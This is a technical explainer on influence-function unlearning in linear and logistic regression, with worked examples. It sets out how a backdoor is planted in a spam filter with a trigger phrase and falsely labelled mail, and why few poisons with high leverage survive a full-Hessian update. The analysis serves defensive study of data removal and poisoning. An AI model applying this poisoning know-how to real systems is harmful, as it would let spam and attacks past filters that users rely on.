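# Influence-function unlearning in linear and logistic models, and how backdoor poisoning can defeat it

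## What does it mean to remove training data from a model, and what is a backdoor?

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen training examples from a machine-learning model that has already learned from them. Even after the examples are deleted from a database, their effect remains in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. The sure way to remove that effect is to retrain the model without the examples. Unlearning methods aim for the same result with less computation, and influence-function unlearning uses a formula to calculate a single change to the parameters. In linear and logistic regression, the result can be compared directly with that of retraining. Any difference between them becomes a security concern when an attacker planted the examples to control the model's answers.

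### Training and the single best model

A training set is a list of n examples, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). Each x is a list of numbers called features, and each y is the answer the model should give. In a spam filter, the features might record which words a message contains, with y = +1 for spam and y = −1 for legitimate mail. A linear model has one parameter, or weight, per feature, and θ is the list of these weights. To score a message, the model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results, which is written θ·x. Linear regression uses this score as its prediction. Logistic regression converts the score s into a probability of spam with the sigmoid function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a score above zero means spam is the more likely label.

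Training is the search for a good θ. A loss function ℓ measures how badly the model does on one example, and training minimises the total:

J(θ) = Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

The second term is L2 regularisation, also known as ridge regularisation. The owner picks the positive number λ, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights, so the term penalises large weights.

Two kinds of derivative describe J near any given θ. The gradient is the list of slopes, one per weight, and every slope is zero at the lowest point of J. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature, or how fast the slope changes as θ moves in a particular direction. The lower the curvature in a direction, the farther the weights can move from the lowest point in that direction before J rises much. In the logistic row of the formulas for a single example, p = σ(yθ·x) is the probability that the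 model gives to the example's own label.

| Model | Loss | Gradient | Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | ½(θ·x − y)² | (θ·x − y)x | xxᵀ |
| Logistic regression | log(1 + e^(−yθ·x)) | −(1 − p)yx | p(1 − p)xxᵀ |

xxᵀ is the matrix of all products of pairs of features. The Hessian depends on the weights in logistic regression, through p, but not in linear regression. In logistic regression, an example that the model classifies with great confidence, rightly or wrongly, contributes almost no curvature. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, use the same two models but leave out the ½ in the squared loss and write the penalty as λn/2, so it shrinks whenever an example is removed from the training set. In the formula for J above, λ stays the same.

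J is strictly convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points of its graph runs above the graph. Most of the later argument needs this property. A strictly convex function cannot have two lowest points, since the point halfway between them would be lower than either. J is strictly convex because it curves upward in every direction. Along any direction v of length one, each example contributes curvature proportional to (v·x)², which is never negative, and the ridge term adds λ. The total curvature is therefore at least λ in every direction, which also guarantees that a lowest point exists. Without the ridge term, J can have many lowest points or none. Linear regression with more features than examples has infinitely many best fits, and logistic regression on perfectly separable data has none, because scaling up the weights keeps lowering the loss.

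The forget set T contains the examples that the owner has decided, or been asked, to remove. Dropping their losses from the sum and keeping the ridge term gives the remaining-data loss J₋(θ), which is strictly convex for the same reason as J and so has exactly one minimiser. The owner's current model is θ*, the minimiser of J, and the retrained model is θ₋, the minimiser of J₋. Because θ₋ is unique, we can measure how far the result of any shortcut is from it.

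Deep neural networks have no such fixed target. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, a report for the European Data Protection Board, notes that random batches, random ordering and the choice of optimiser can all make the same algorithm produce different models from the same data. This is why Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, turned from neural networks to linear and logistic regression to explain the failures they had observed.

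### Why owners remove data

Privacy law is one reason to remove training data. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')*, requires whoever controls personal data to erase them without undue delay if the person they describe asks and one of several grounds applies. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists withdrawn consent and unlawful processing among these grounds.

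How far this duty extends to a trained model is less settled. Shrishak takes erasure to cover both the data and their influence on the model, and adds that retraining works well for small models. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that full retraining is the most compliant response, but disagreement over whether a person can demand it. Some legal scholars find a basis for that demand in Article 17, while the French regulator, CNIL, has written that high cost may justify a refusal. Under CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), an owner who still holds the data should consider retraining unless the burden is disproportionate. The owner may collect several requests and retrain once, but must answer within one month, or three in complex cases. An owner whose linear model trains in seconds would probably struggle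 to justify a refusal on grounds of cost. A quick update instead of retraining becomes more attractive as the data and the number of requests grow.

The other reason an owner might remove training data is to undo the damage if some of it turns out to be poisoned. Guo and colleagues mention this reason alongside erasure requests.

### Poisons and backdoors in a spam filter

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), defines poisoning as an attack on a learning algorithm during its training stage. Spam filters are an easy case to picture because outsiders write much of their training data. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, considered an organisation that retrains its filter every week or so on the mail it receives. Anyone who can send that organisation an email can then add to the training set. They filled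 messages with tens of thousands of ordinary words and let the filter, a widely used program named SpamBayes, train on them as spam. Legitimate mail contains the same words, so its spam scores rose. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, the filter misjudged so much legitimate mail that most users would have had no reason to keep it. (The messages were few but enormous. At 2% of the mail, one version of the attack held more than six times as many words as all the original messages together.)

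NIST classes an attack of that kind as availability poisoning and observes that ordinary performance measures usually expose it. A backdoor is much harder to notice. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) describes a backdoor attack as poisoning a model so that it gives the attacker's chosen label to any input containing a chosen pattern, called the trigger, but treats other inputs normally. The standard method is to add the trigger to examples of one class and label them as another. Nothing else in these examples explains the new label, so the model can only use the trigger to predict it.

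To backdoor a linear spam filter this way, the attacker takes ordinary spam, adds a phrase that nobody else uses, such as "heron ledger 88", and gets the messages into the training set with the label "legitimate". Because the other words in these messages indicate spam, training fits the planted labels mainly by giving the phrase a large negative weight. The attacker can then add the phrase to any new spam message to pull its score below zero. In all other mail the phrase feature is zero, so its weight has no effect. A few planted messages will only slightly change the weights of ordinary spam words, so a test on normal mail will show almost no loss of accuracy.

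Obtaining the false label is the difficult step. Nelson and colleagues assumed that attack mail always enters training as spam, but noted that mail labelled legitimate could support stronger attacks, which deliver spam to the inbox. Where user reports feed the training data, an attacker can try to buy or fake such labels. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, described spammer groups reporting huge numbers of spam messages to Gmail as "not spam", in at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Gmail's defences at the time included a large linear classifier. Those campaigns tried to shift the general boundary between spam and legitimate mail, and Bursztein mentions no trigger, so they are evidence that attackers use false reports but not that a backdoor has worked. NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control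 over training.

The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label. It makes sense to count only inputs whose correct label is different, which here means spam that carries the phrase. Even a clean model will mislabel some of this spam, so its rate will not be zero. If the retrained filter lets 3% of spam through with or without the phrase, completely removing the backdoor would lower the attack success rate to 3%.

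### The order of events

1. The attacker plants the poisoned examples in the training set.
2. The owner trains on everything and obtains θ*.
3. The poisons come to light, and the owner lists them. The list is the forget set T.
4. The owner runs the unlearning update on θ* and puts the updated model into service.
5. The attacker presents an input that carries the trigger.

Pawelczyk and colleagues follow the same sequence in their tests and measure the effect of the poisons twice, after training and after unlearning. The attacker cannot act between the first step and the last, so anything that helps the backdoor survive the update must already be in the planted examples. The attacker may well have foreseen that the owner would find those examples.

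We assume for now that the list of examples to remove includes every poisoned one. This favours the owner, because poisoned data can be hard to find. Some detection methods trace a wrong answer back to the examples behind it, but NIST warns that screening the training data works less well against stealthy attacks. An incomplete list is a separate problem, which would defeat retraining too. With a complete list, retraining leaves no poison behind, so any success the attacker has beyond what they would have against the retrained model comes from error in the update.

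### What counts as success

Retraining the spam filter on the remaining messages removes the backdoor if none of them contains the phrase. In that case, the slope of J₋ with respect to the phrase's weight comes only from the ridge term, which contributes λ times that weight. The slope is zero at the minimum, so the weight is exactly zero too, and the trigger has no effect on the score. The position paper *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) states the general principle that if unlearning is equivalent to retraining without the poisons, the behaviour they induced should disappear.

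Pawelczyk and colleagues explain that a higher loss on the forgotten examples does not by itself show that removal succeeded, because the correct loss depends on which examples were forgotten. A model retrained without an entire class of images should fail on that class, but one retrained without a random handful of clean images should do about as well on them as before. We can therefore tell whether a high loss is correct only by comparing it with the retrained model's loss.

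The loss on poisoned examples may rise, but by too little. In this example, the ordinary words in a planted message give it a score of +2. Their weights stay fixed, and only the weight on the phrase varies. The weights are invented, but the losses follow from the logistic formula with y = −1, the planted label.

| Weight on the phrase | Score | Loss on the planted example | Label the filter gives |
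|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (poisoned model) | −3 | 0.05 | legitimate |
| −2.5 (timid update) | −0.5 | 0.47 | legitimate |
| 0 (retrained model) | +2 | 2.13 | spam |
| +4 (excessive update) | +6 | 6.00 | spam |

The update that is too small multiplies the loss almost tenfold, and the attacker's message still reaches the inbox. The update that is too large produces the highest loss and removes the backdoor, but it also adds 4 to the score of any legitimate message containing the phrase, enough to send many of them to the spam folder. The proper test is whether the updated model treats both triggered and ordinary inputs as the retrained model does.

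Honoring an erasure request and removing a poison have the same target, θ₋, but tolerate different errors. Guo and colleagues give the example of a regression in which each feature occurs in only one training example. If that feature's weight is tiny but not zero after removal, it reveals that the example was once in the training set, so the removal fails if its purpose was privacy. A leftover weight of −0.01 on "heron ledger 88" would likewise reveal that the planted messages were in the training set, but the phrase could get spam past the filter only if the spam already scored within 0.01 of the boundary.

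## How is an influence-function update built for linear and logistic regression?

At the trained parameters θ*, the gradients of all the losses and the ridge term sum to zero. Removing the forget set, whose gradients sum to g_T, upsets this balance, so the optimal weights shift. The shift is approximately g_T multiplied by the inverse of the Hessian, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Influence-function updates calculate this approximate shift without retraining the model. Nearly all of them start from g_T, and they differ mainly in which Hessian they use.

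### The full-Hessian update

Deletion is abrupt, since an example is either in the training set or out of it, and calculus needs something that changes smoothly. The derivation therefore multiplies the forget set's losses by a number w that can take any value from 1 down to 0:

J_w(θ) = J₋(θ) + w Σ_{i∈T} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

J_w is the original training loss J when w = 1 and the remaining-data loss J₋ when w = 0. Like J, every J_w has a single minimiser θ(w). As w falls from 1 to 0, θ(w) moves from the current model, θ(1) = θ*, to the retrained model, θ(0) = θ₋. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, built the same path for one example by "upweighting" it, which means adding a small multiple ε of its loss to the average training loss. Setting ε = −1/n deletes the example.

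The update takes four steps from here.

1. Write down the optimality condition. The slope of J_w is zero at its minimiser, so ∇J₋(θ(w)) + w·g_T(θ(w)) = 0, where g_T(θ) is the sum of the forget set's gradients at θ.
2. Differentiate the condition with respect to w. Both terms change because θ(w) moves, and the second also changes because w multiplies it. The result is [∇²J₋ + w·H_T]θ′(w) + g_T = 0, where H_T is the forget set's own Hessian.
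3. Set w = 1. The bracket is now H, the Hessian of the whole training loss at θ*, and so θ′(1) = −H⁻¹g_T.
4. Extrapolate. Going from w = 1 to w = 0 is a change of −1, and a straight line with that slope ends at

θ* + H⁻¹g_T

This is the full-Hessian update. The ridge term guarantees that the Hessian has an inverse. For both models, the quantities in the update are sums of the single-example formulas. Here p is again the probability that the model gives to an example's own label, and I is the identity matrix.

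| | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| g_T | Σ_T (θ*·x − y)x | −Σ_T (1 − p)yx |
| H_T | Σ_T xxᵀ | Σ_T p(1 − p)xxᵀ |
| H | Σ_all xxᵀ + λI | Σ_all p(1 − p)xxᵀ + λI |

When the ridge penalty is fixed, it appears in H but not in g_T, because deleting examples does not change it. In Guo and colleagues' version, the penalty shrinks with each deletion, so their gradient term includes an extra λθ* per deleted example. Applying their formula to a model with a fixed penalty would wrongly approximate retraining with a smaller penalty.

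An invented regression with one feature and λ = 1 illustrates the extrapolation. We keep two examples, each with x = 1 and y = 3, and remove a third with x = 3 and y = 0. Training on all three gives θ* = 0.5, and retraining without the third gives θ₋ = 2. The curvature is 1 + 1 + 9 + 1 = 12 and the gradient g_T is (1.5 − 0) × 3 = 4.5, so the full-Hessian update adds 4.5/12 = 0.375.

| w | Exact minimiser θ(w) | Straight-line estimate |
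|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.88 |

The line is accurate near w = 1 but greatly underestimates the change in θ as w approaches 0. As w shrinks, the third example constrains θ less, so the same change in w moves θ further. At w = 0, θ changes 16 times as fast as at w = 1, but the full-Hessian update uses only the rate at w = 1.

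### The leave-out update

Newton's method also gives an estimate of θ₋ starting from θ*, without using the path. It approximates the function being minimised by a quadratic with the same slope and curvature at the current point, then moves to that quadratic's minimum. This step is minus the inverse Hessian times the gradient.

Apply one such jump to J₋, starting at θ*. The gradient of J₋ there is −g_T, because the full gradient is zero and the forget set supplied g_T of it. The Hessian of J₋ there is H − H_T. The two minus signs cancel, and the jump ends at

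θ* + (H − H_T)⁻¹g_T

This is the leave-out update, which uses the same gradient term as the full-Hessian update but multiplies it by the inverse of the Hessian computed on only the remaining data.

In linear regression, this step gives the retrained model exactly. The Hessian does not depend on θ, so J₋ is quadratic. Its quadratic approximation is therefore exact and has its minimum at θ₋. In the small regression, H − H_T = 3, so the step gives 0.5 + 4.5/3 = 2. Izzo, Smart and colleagues (2021), in *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models*, accordingly treat a Newton step in linear regression as a way of retraining rather than an approximation to it.

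Logistic regression is more complicated because p(1 − p) changes with θ. Suppose a spam filter has a single feature, which is 1 if a message contains the word "invoice" and 0 otherwise, and λ is again 1. The word occurs in 8 spam messages and 8 legitimate ones, so training gives it a weight of zero. The owner must delete six of those legitimate messages. At a weight of zero, every message with the word has p = ½, so each one contributes a gradient of size ½ and a curvature of ¼. That gives g_T = 3, H = 16/4 + 1 = 5 and H_T = 6/4 = 1.5.

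The full-Hessian update sets the weight to 3/5 = 0.6, the leave-out update sets it to 3/3.5 ≈ 0.857, and retraining gives 0.897. The leave-out update stops a little short because the remaining messages contribute less curvature as the filter assigns a higher spam probability to messages containing "invoice". The total curvature, including the ridge term, falls from 3.5 at the starting weight to about 3.06 at the retrained weight. At 0.857, the slope of J₋ is still about −0.12. Guo and colleagues call this slope the gradient residual, and it is zero only at the retrained model. A second Newton step, with the curvature recalculated at 0.857, reaches 0.897.

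### One name for both rules

Papers use "influence function" for each of these updates. Guo and colleagues calculate the Hessian on the remaining data, so their method is the leave-out update, yet they write that the step is "also known as the influence function" and cite Koh and Liang. The Hessian in Koh and Liang's formula averages over all n training examples, including the one to be removed. Koh and Liang add to the confusion by explaining their own rule as a quadratic approximation followed by "a single Newton step". It is a Newton step, but the quadratic has the curvature of the full loss.

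Koh and Liang's appendix shows how closely the leave-out and full-Hessian updates are related. Partway through the derivation, the matrix to be inverted is the Hessian of the average loss plus ε times the Hessian of the single example. Setting ε = −1/n at that step gives the leave-out update. Koh and Liang instead keep only terms proportional to ε, which removes the example's Hessian from the inverse and gives the full-Hessian update. The omission makes no difference when ε is vanishingly small, but when an example is actually deleted, the dropped term is its entire contribution to the curvature.

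Other papers use separate names for the two updates. Izzo and colleagues call the rule of Guo and colleagues "Newton's method" and the full-Hessian one the "influence method". Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) make the same distinction with slightly different labels in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*. Readers can tell which update a paper uses by checking whether the sum inside the inverted matrix includes the forget set, as it does in the full Hessian.

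Statisticians developed influence formulas to find data points that had too much effect on a fit. As Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) explain in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, one outlier can shift a least-squares model by any amount. Rubinstein and Hopkins trace the earliest precursor to work by von Mises in the 1940s. Hampel (1974) measured local robustness with what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator with respect to the data, and the full-Hessian update is based on this idea. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a measure of how much each data point contributes to a least-squares estimate. Koh and Liang, like Guo and colleagues, credit the influence formula to Cook and Weisberg's 1982 book, *Residuals and Influence in Regression*.

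Pregibon (1981), in *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, extended the approach to logistic regression and pointed out that the diagnostics require little computation beyond an ordinary fit. He estimated the model without a given example by taking a Newton step, so his method belongs on the leave-out side. By 1996, Hansen and Larsen were calling such a step "linear unlearning", though they wanted it for cross-validation, which tests a model on examples held back from training. Koh and Liang later brought influence functions to large machine-learning models, noting that an earlier study by Cook and Weisberg had used 24 data points and 10 parameters.

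Most of this work did not need to produce a corrected model. Choosing which points to re-examine requires only that they be ranked correctly, and the ranking is still correct if every estimate is half the true size. Deploying the updated weights requires estimates of the right size as well.

### Leverage

For a single example, one number determines how far apart the two updates are. Removing an example subtracts a matrix of the form uuᵀ from the Hessian, where u is the feature vector x in linear regression. The Sherman-Morrison identity gives the inverse of the result without a new inversion:

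(H − uuᵀ)⁻¹ = H⁻¹ + H⁻¹uuᵀH⁻¹ / (1 − uᵀH⁻¹u)

Set u = x and apply both sides to the example's gradient g, which is a multiple of x. The second term on the right becomes a multiple of the first, and together they make

(H − xxᵀ)⁻¹g = H⁻¹g / (1 − h), where h = xᵀH⁻¹x

The number h is the example's leverage. The leave-out step is the full-Hessian step divided by 1 − h. For least squares, the leave-out step is exact, so the full-Hessian update covers a fraction 1 − h of the distance to the retrained model. In the small regression, the deleted example supplied 9 of the 12 units of curvature, so its leverage is 0.75, and the full-Hessian update moved the parameter by 0.375 instead of the correct 1.5.

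Leverage, h, is the share of the curvature along an example's own direction that comes from that example. It cannot be negative, and it stays below 1 because the ridge term always contributes some of the curvature. Leverage is low for an example that resembles many others, and high for the only example with a given feature unless λ is large. In linear regression, h does not depend on the label, so a wrong label makes g and both updates larger but does not change the ratio between the updates.

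In logistic regression each example's curvature carries the factor p(1 − p), so u is x times the square root of that factor and

h = p(1 − p)·xᵀH⁻¹x

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, give the same formula, except that p is now the predicted probability. The two updates again differ by the factor 1/(1 − h), but neither is exact now. Because of the extra factor p(1 − p), leverage depends on the fitted model as well as the data. For a message on the boundary, where the score is zero, p(1 − p) is 0.25. At a score of 4 or −4 it is about 0.018, so with the same features and the same H the message would have about one fourteenth of the leverage.

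The leverages in a training set sum to the trace of H⁻¹(H − λI), which is at most d, the number of features, so the average leverage is at most d/n. With ten features and 10,000 examples, the average cannot exceed 0.001, and the choice between the updates hardly matters for a typical example. The bound can be much higher for text models. One of the datasets in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, drawn from the Enron email collection, has 3,294 word features and 4,137 messages, which gives a bound of about 0.8. Regularisation lowers the actual average. As λ grows, the ridge term dominates the curvature, every leverage shrinks towards zero and the updates approach one another.

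A forget set usually holds more than one example. Rearranging the leave-out formula gives its step as

(I − H⁻¹H_T)⁻¹ H⁻¹g_T

and the matrix H⁻¹H_T now does the job that h did. It has certain directions that it only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalues are the factors by which it does so. All of them lie between 0 and 1, and the largest is the group leverage. In a direction with eigenvalue μ, the full-Hessian update covers a share 1 − μ of the leave-out step.

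A group of examples can have high leverage even when each example's leverage is low. In the "invoice" filter, each deleted message has a leverage of 0.25/5 = 0.05, but the six together contribute 1.5 of the 5 units of curvature, a group leverage of 0.3, so the full-Hessian update moved the weight by 0.6, or 70% of the leave-out step. In general, k identical examples, each with leverage h, have a group leverage of kh.

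### What one update costs

Most of the computation happens before any request arrives. According to Koh and Liang, forming the full Hessian takes on the order of nd² arithmetic operations, and inverting it takes on the order of d³. With the inverse stored, a full-Hessian update requires the gradients of the k forgotten examples and one matrix-vector multiplication, which takes on the order of d² operations.

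The leave-out update needs a different inverse for every forget set. Guo and colleagues form the Hessian in advance and invert it at removal time, which takes on the order of d³ operations. Updating a stored inverse with the Woodbury identity, which extends Sherman-Morrison from one example to k, takes less computation. It replaces the inversion of a d × d matrix with that of a k × k matrix, and Izzo and colleagues put the total on the order of kd² operations. The k × k matrix is I − UᵀH⁻¹U, where U has one column u for each forgotten example. The diagonal entries of UᵀH⁻¹U are the leverages of the individual examples and its largest eigenvalue is the group leverage, so an owner who computes the update this way can get both with little extra work.

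For a model with 3,000 features, 30,000 training examples and 50 deletions, the formulas give these rough counts:

| Operation | Order of cost | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Form the full Hessian, in advance | nd² | 270 billion |
| Invert it, in advance | d³ | 27 billion |
| Full-Hessian update | d² | 9 million |
| Leave-out update by Woodbury | kd² | 450 million |
| Leave-out update by fresh inversion | d³ | 27 billion |

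The leave-out update takes 50 times as much computation as the full-Hessian one here, but still only a six-hundredth of what forming the Hessian takes. Rubinstein and Hopkins explain that Newton steps are rare at scale because each new set of deletions needs its own inverse, whereas the full-Hessian rule reuses a single inverse for every set. That matters a great deal in data attribution, which estimates how a model depends on its training data, because an analyst may ask about thousands of hypothetical deletions. A model owner with one list of poisoned messages to remove does the extra computation only once.

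When d is too large to store the d × d Hessian, Koh and Liang compute H⁻¹v, for a given vector v, by conjugate gradients, an iterative method that needs only products of the Hessian with a vector. Each product takes on the order of nd operations. They also used an approximation that needs less computation because it samples one training example per step, and found it accurate on a logistic model with 7,840 parameters and 55,000 images of digits. With conjugate gradients, the leave-out update no longer takes more computation, because leaving the forget set out of the sum slightly reduces the work for each product.

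These figures omit the extra computation that repeated deletion requests require. In linear regression, the Woodbury identity gives the new inverse along with the new weights, so the next deletion can reuse it. In logistic regression, each deletion changes the weights and therefore p(1 − p) for every remaining example, so an accurate Hessian requires another pass through the data. Izzo and colleagues set this problem aside and analyse a single batch of deletions.

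### Variants

Izzo and colleagues designed the projective residual update so that its computation time grows in proportion to d instead of d². It uses an old result from regression diagnostics. In linear regression, the retrained model's error on a deleted example equals the current model's error divided by 1 − h. In the small regression above, the current model predicts 1.5 for an example whose label is 0. Dividing by 0.25 gives 6, which is what the retrained model predicts. The calculation extends to k examples at once and takes about k³ operations.

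The method then treats those predictions as labels and moves the weights by the smallest amount that makes the current model agree with the retrained one on all the deleted examples. Izzo and colleagues proved that the result is the exact parameter change projected onto the span of the deleted feature vectors, which is the set of all sums of multiples of those vectors. No other update built from the same vectors gets closer to θ₋. The update omits any part of the correct change that lies outside the span. For logistic regression, the method projects the leave-out step in the same way.

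The projective update's running time grows as k²d, so it suits deleting a few examples from data with many features. On synthetic data with 3,000 features, the projective update for one example took 0.03% of the time of full retraining, and the full-Hessian update took 0.28%. For 50 examples, the projective update was slower, at 0.59% compared with 0.33%. These times exclude preparation, which for the projective method includes computing a matrix with a row and a column for every training example, or 900 million entries for 30,000 examples.

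*Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, by Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues, extends unlearning from deleting examples to correcting them. The owner supplies corrected versions of the affected examples, and the update depends on D, the gradients of the corrected versions minus those of the originals, all taken at θ*. The second-order update is −H⁻¹D, with the full Hessian. The first-order update is −τD, where τ is a small number called the unlearning rate. It doesn't need the Hessian, but the owner has to tune τ against a measure of whether the unlearning worked. If the corrected set is empty, D equals −g_T and the second-order update becomes the full-Hessian update.

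The full Hessian suits label correction much better than deletion. In both linear and logistic regression, an example's curvature does not depend on its label, because xxᵀ contains no y and p(1 − p) has the same value for either label. Correcting a label therefore leaves the Hessian at θ* unchanged, so the second-order update is a true Newton step on the corrected data and is exact for linear regression. However, label correction targets a different model from deletion. Relabelling the planted "heron ledger 88" messages as spam would make the filter treat the phrase as a sign of spam, while the model retrained without those messages gives it a weight of zero.

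Warnecke and colleagues also describe how to remove a feature. The owner sets it to zero in every example that contains it, updates the weights and then drops the feature from the model. They prove that training with the feature set to zero is equivalent to training without it for models that use their inputs only through a product such as θ·x. For a linear model with about 2,000 parameters, the update took less than a second.

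The rescaled influence function in *Rescaled Influence Functions* is a compromise between the two basic updates. It calculates a leave-out step for each forgotten example as if only that example were removed, then adds the steps together. In linear and logistic regression, this means dividing each example's full-Hessian step by its own 1 − h. The sum is as convenient as the full-Hessian update because an analyst can score every example once and then add up the scores for any set. In their later paper, Rubinstein and Hopkins also multiply the sum by n/(n − k). This doubly rescaled version accounts for the general loss of curvature when a large random part of the data is removed.

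Applied to the "invoice" filter, the rules give the following weights.

| Rule | Weight on "invoice" after the update |
|---|---|
| First-order, with τ = 0.1 | 0.300 |
| Full-Hessian | 0.600 |
| Rescaled | 0.632 |
| Leave-out | 0.857 |
| Projective residual | 0.857 |
| Doubly rescaled | 1.011 |
| Retrained model | 0.897 |

The projective update matches the leave-out update only because the filter has a single feature, so the deleted messages span the whole feature space. The doubly rescaled rule overshoots, but this dataset is far smaller than those it is meant for. The rescaled rule barely improves on the full-Hessian one, for a reason that can also arise in larger datasets. It divides each message's step by 0.95, to allow for that message's own leverage of 0.05, when it should divide by 0.7 because the group leverage is 0.3. The proof in *Rescaled Influence Functions* that rescaling works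 assumes that the gradients and curvatures of different examples hardly overlap, which is reasonable for varied examples in many dimensions. But identical examples overlap completely. Ten of them with a leverage of 0.09 each have a group leverage of 0.9. In linear regression, the full-Hessian update would cover 10% of the distance to the retrained model, and the rescaled update 11%.

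## Why can a backdoor survive the update?

The full-Hessian update corrects too little in any direction where the forget set supplied most of the curvature. A backdoor relies on a trigger that clean data rarely or never contain, so the poisoned examples supply nearly all the curvature in the trigger's direction. The update therefore does worst on the trigger's weight, which the owner most needs to correct.

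### The share that survives

In linear regression, the error of the full-Hessian update has an exact formula. The remaining-data loss J₋ is quadratic, with Hessian H − H_T and its minimum at θ₋, so its gradient at any θ is (H − H_T)(θ − θ₋). At θ* that gradient is also −g_T, which means

g_T = (H − H_T)(θ₋ − θ*)

Multiplying both sides by H⁻¹ gives the full-Hessian step, (I − H⁻¹H_T)(θ₋ − θ*). Adding the step to θ* and subtracting θ₋ leaves

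(θ* + H⁻¹g_T) − θ₋ = H⁻¹H_T(θ* − θ₋)

The left side is the gap between the updated model and the retrained one, and the right side is the gap before the update, multiplied by H⁻¹H_T. In a direction where that matrix has eigenvalue μ, a share μ of the gap survives. The largest possible share is the group leverage. H⁻¹H_T depends only on the features and the ridge term, so the labels of the forgotten examples affect the size of the original gap but not the share that survives in each direction.

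If all the forgotten examples have the same features, the whole gap lies in the one direction where μ is not zero, and every weight keeps exactly that share of its error. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, proved a matching result for k copies of one example in binary classifiers, including logistic regression. The leave-out step changes a test score by the full-Hessian estimate divided by 1 − kh, where h is the leverage of each copy. They note that the correction is large when few of the remaining examples lie in the direction of the removed ones. They were studying data attribution, but this condition also describes a backdoor trigger well.

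### Ten poisons among 110 examples

An invented regression shows the size of the effect. There are 100 clean examples with two features. The first feature is +1 or −1 and always equals the label, and the second, the trigger, is 0. The attacker adds ten poisons whose first feature is −1 and whose trigger is 1, all labelled +1. With λ = 1, the sums are

H = [[111, −10], [−10, 11]] and Σxy = (90, 10)

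The trained weights are H⁻¹ times the second sum. The model predicts label +1 when the score is positive, so the backdoor works if an input from class −1 scores above zero when it carries the trigger.

| Model | Weight on the ordinary feature | Weight on the trigger | Score of a triggered class −1 input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 0.972 | 1.793 | +0.82 |
| After the full-Hessian update | 0.974 | 1.631 | +0.66 |
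| After the leave-out update, or retrained | 0.990 | 0 | −0.99 |

The attack success rate is 100% both before and after the full-Hessian update, and 0% after retraining. All the models classify every untriggered input correctly, so a test on ordinary data would not reveal the difference.

The backdoor survives because the poisons supply most of the curvature along the trigger weight. They contribute 10 of the 11 units, the ridge term contributes the other 1, and the clean examples contribute none. The group leverage is 1,020/1,121, or about 0.91, which is close to the poisons' 10/11 share of that curvature. The triggered score is 1.81 above its retrained value before the update and 1.65 above it afterward, so 91% of the gap remains.

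An owner who noticed the problem might apply the update repeatedly, recalculating the gradient of J₋ at the new weights each time but reusing the stored inverse of H. Each application leaves 91% of the previous gap. The triggered score falls from +0.66 to +0.51, +0.37, +0.25, +0.14 and +0.04, then turns negative, at −0.06, on the seventh application. The trigger weight is still 0.93 at that point, so an attacker who could double the trigger's value at test time would succeed again. Bringing the gap below 0.01 would take 56 applications.

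Changing the number of poisons shows how many the attacker needs.

| Poisons | Group leverage | Triggered score before the update | Triggered score after the full-Hessian update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.01 | −0.49 |
| 2 | 0.67 | +0.34 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.51 | +0.13 |
| 10 | 0.91 | +0.82 | +0.66 |
| 30 | 0.97 | +0.94 | +0.87 |

One poisoned example is just enough to create the backdoor, and three are enough for it to survive the update. Leverage helps the attacker during both training and the update. The planted label is +1 and the retrained model's score on the triggered input is −0.99, a difference of 1.99. Training moves the triggered score towards the planted label by a share μ of that difference, and the update leaves a share μ of that movement in place. The updated score is therefore still μ² × 1.99 above the retrained score.

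### Why ordinary triggers have high leverage

The attacker in this example did nothing to prepare for unlearning. Research on backdoors in general suggests this is typical, because the directions that make a backdoor strong also give it high leverage.

Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* that, when clean data are normally distributed, the trigger should point in the direction where those data vary least. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* for ridge regression with many features, assuming that the trigger is nearly unrelated to the difference between the classes. In their experiments, low-variance directions also worked best for logistic regression and a neural network, both trained on images. They attribute this to clean data providing little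 signal in those directions to counteract the poison.

When features are centred on zero, clean data contribute little curvature in directions where they vary little. By the surviving-share formula, the full-Hessian update performs badly in these directions. An attacker who wants only a strong backdoor will choose such a direction, even without considering unlearning.

Pawelczyk and colleagues found that in logistic regression on features from an image network, removing poisons required a much larger change in the weights than removing random clean examples. In a linear regression, the change needed to remove the poisons was nearly perpendicular to the direction in which gradient descent on clean data moved the weights. They concluded that an unlearning method must use the poisons' own gradients to undo their effect.

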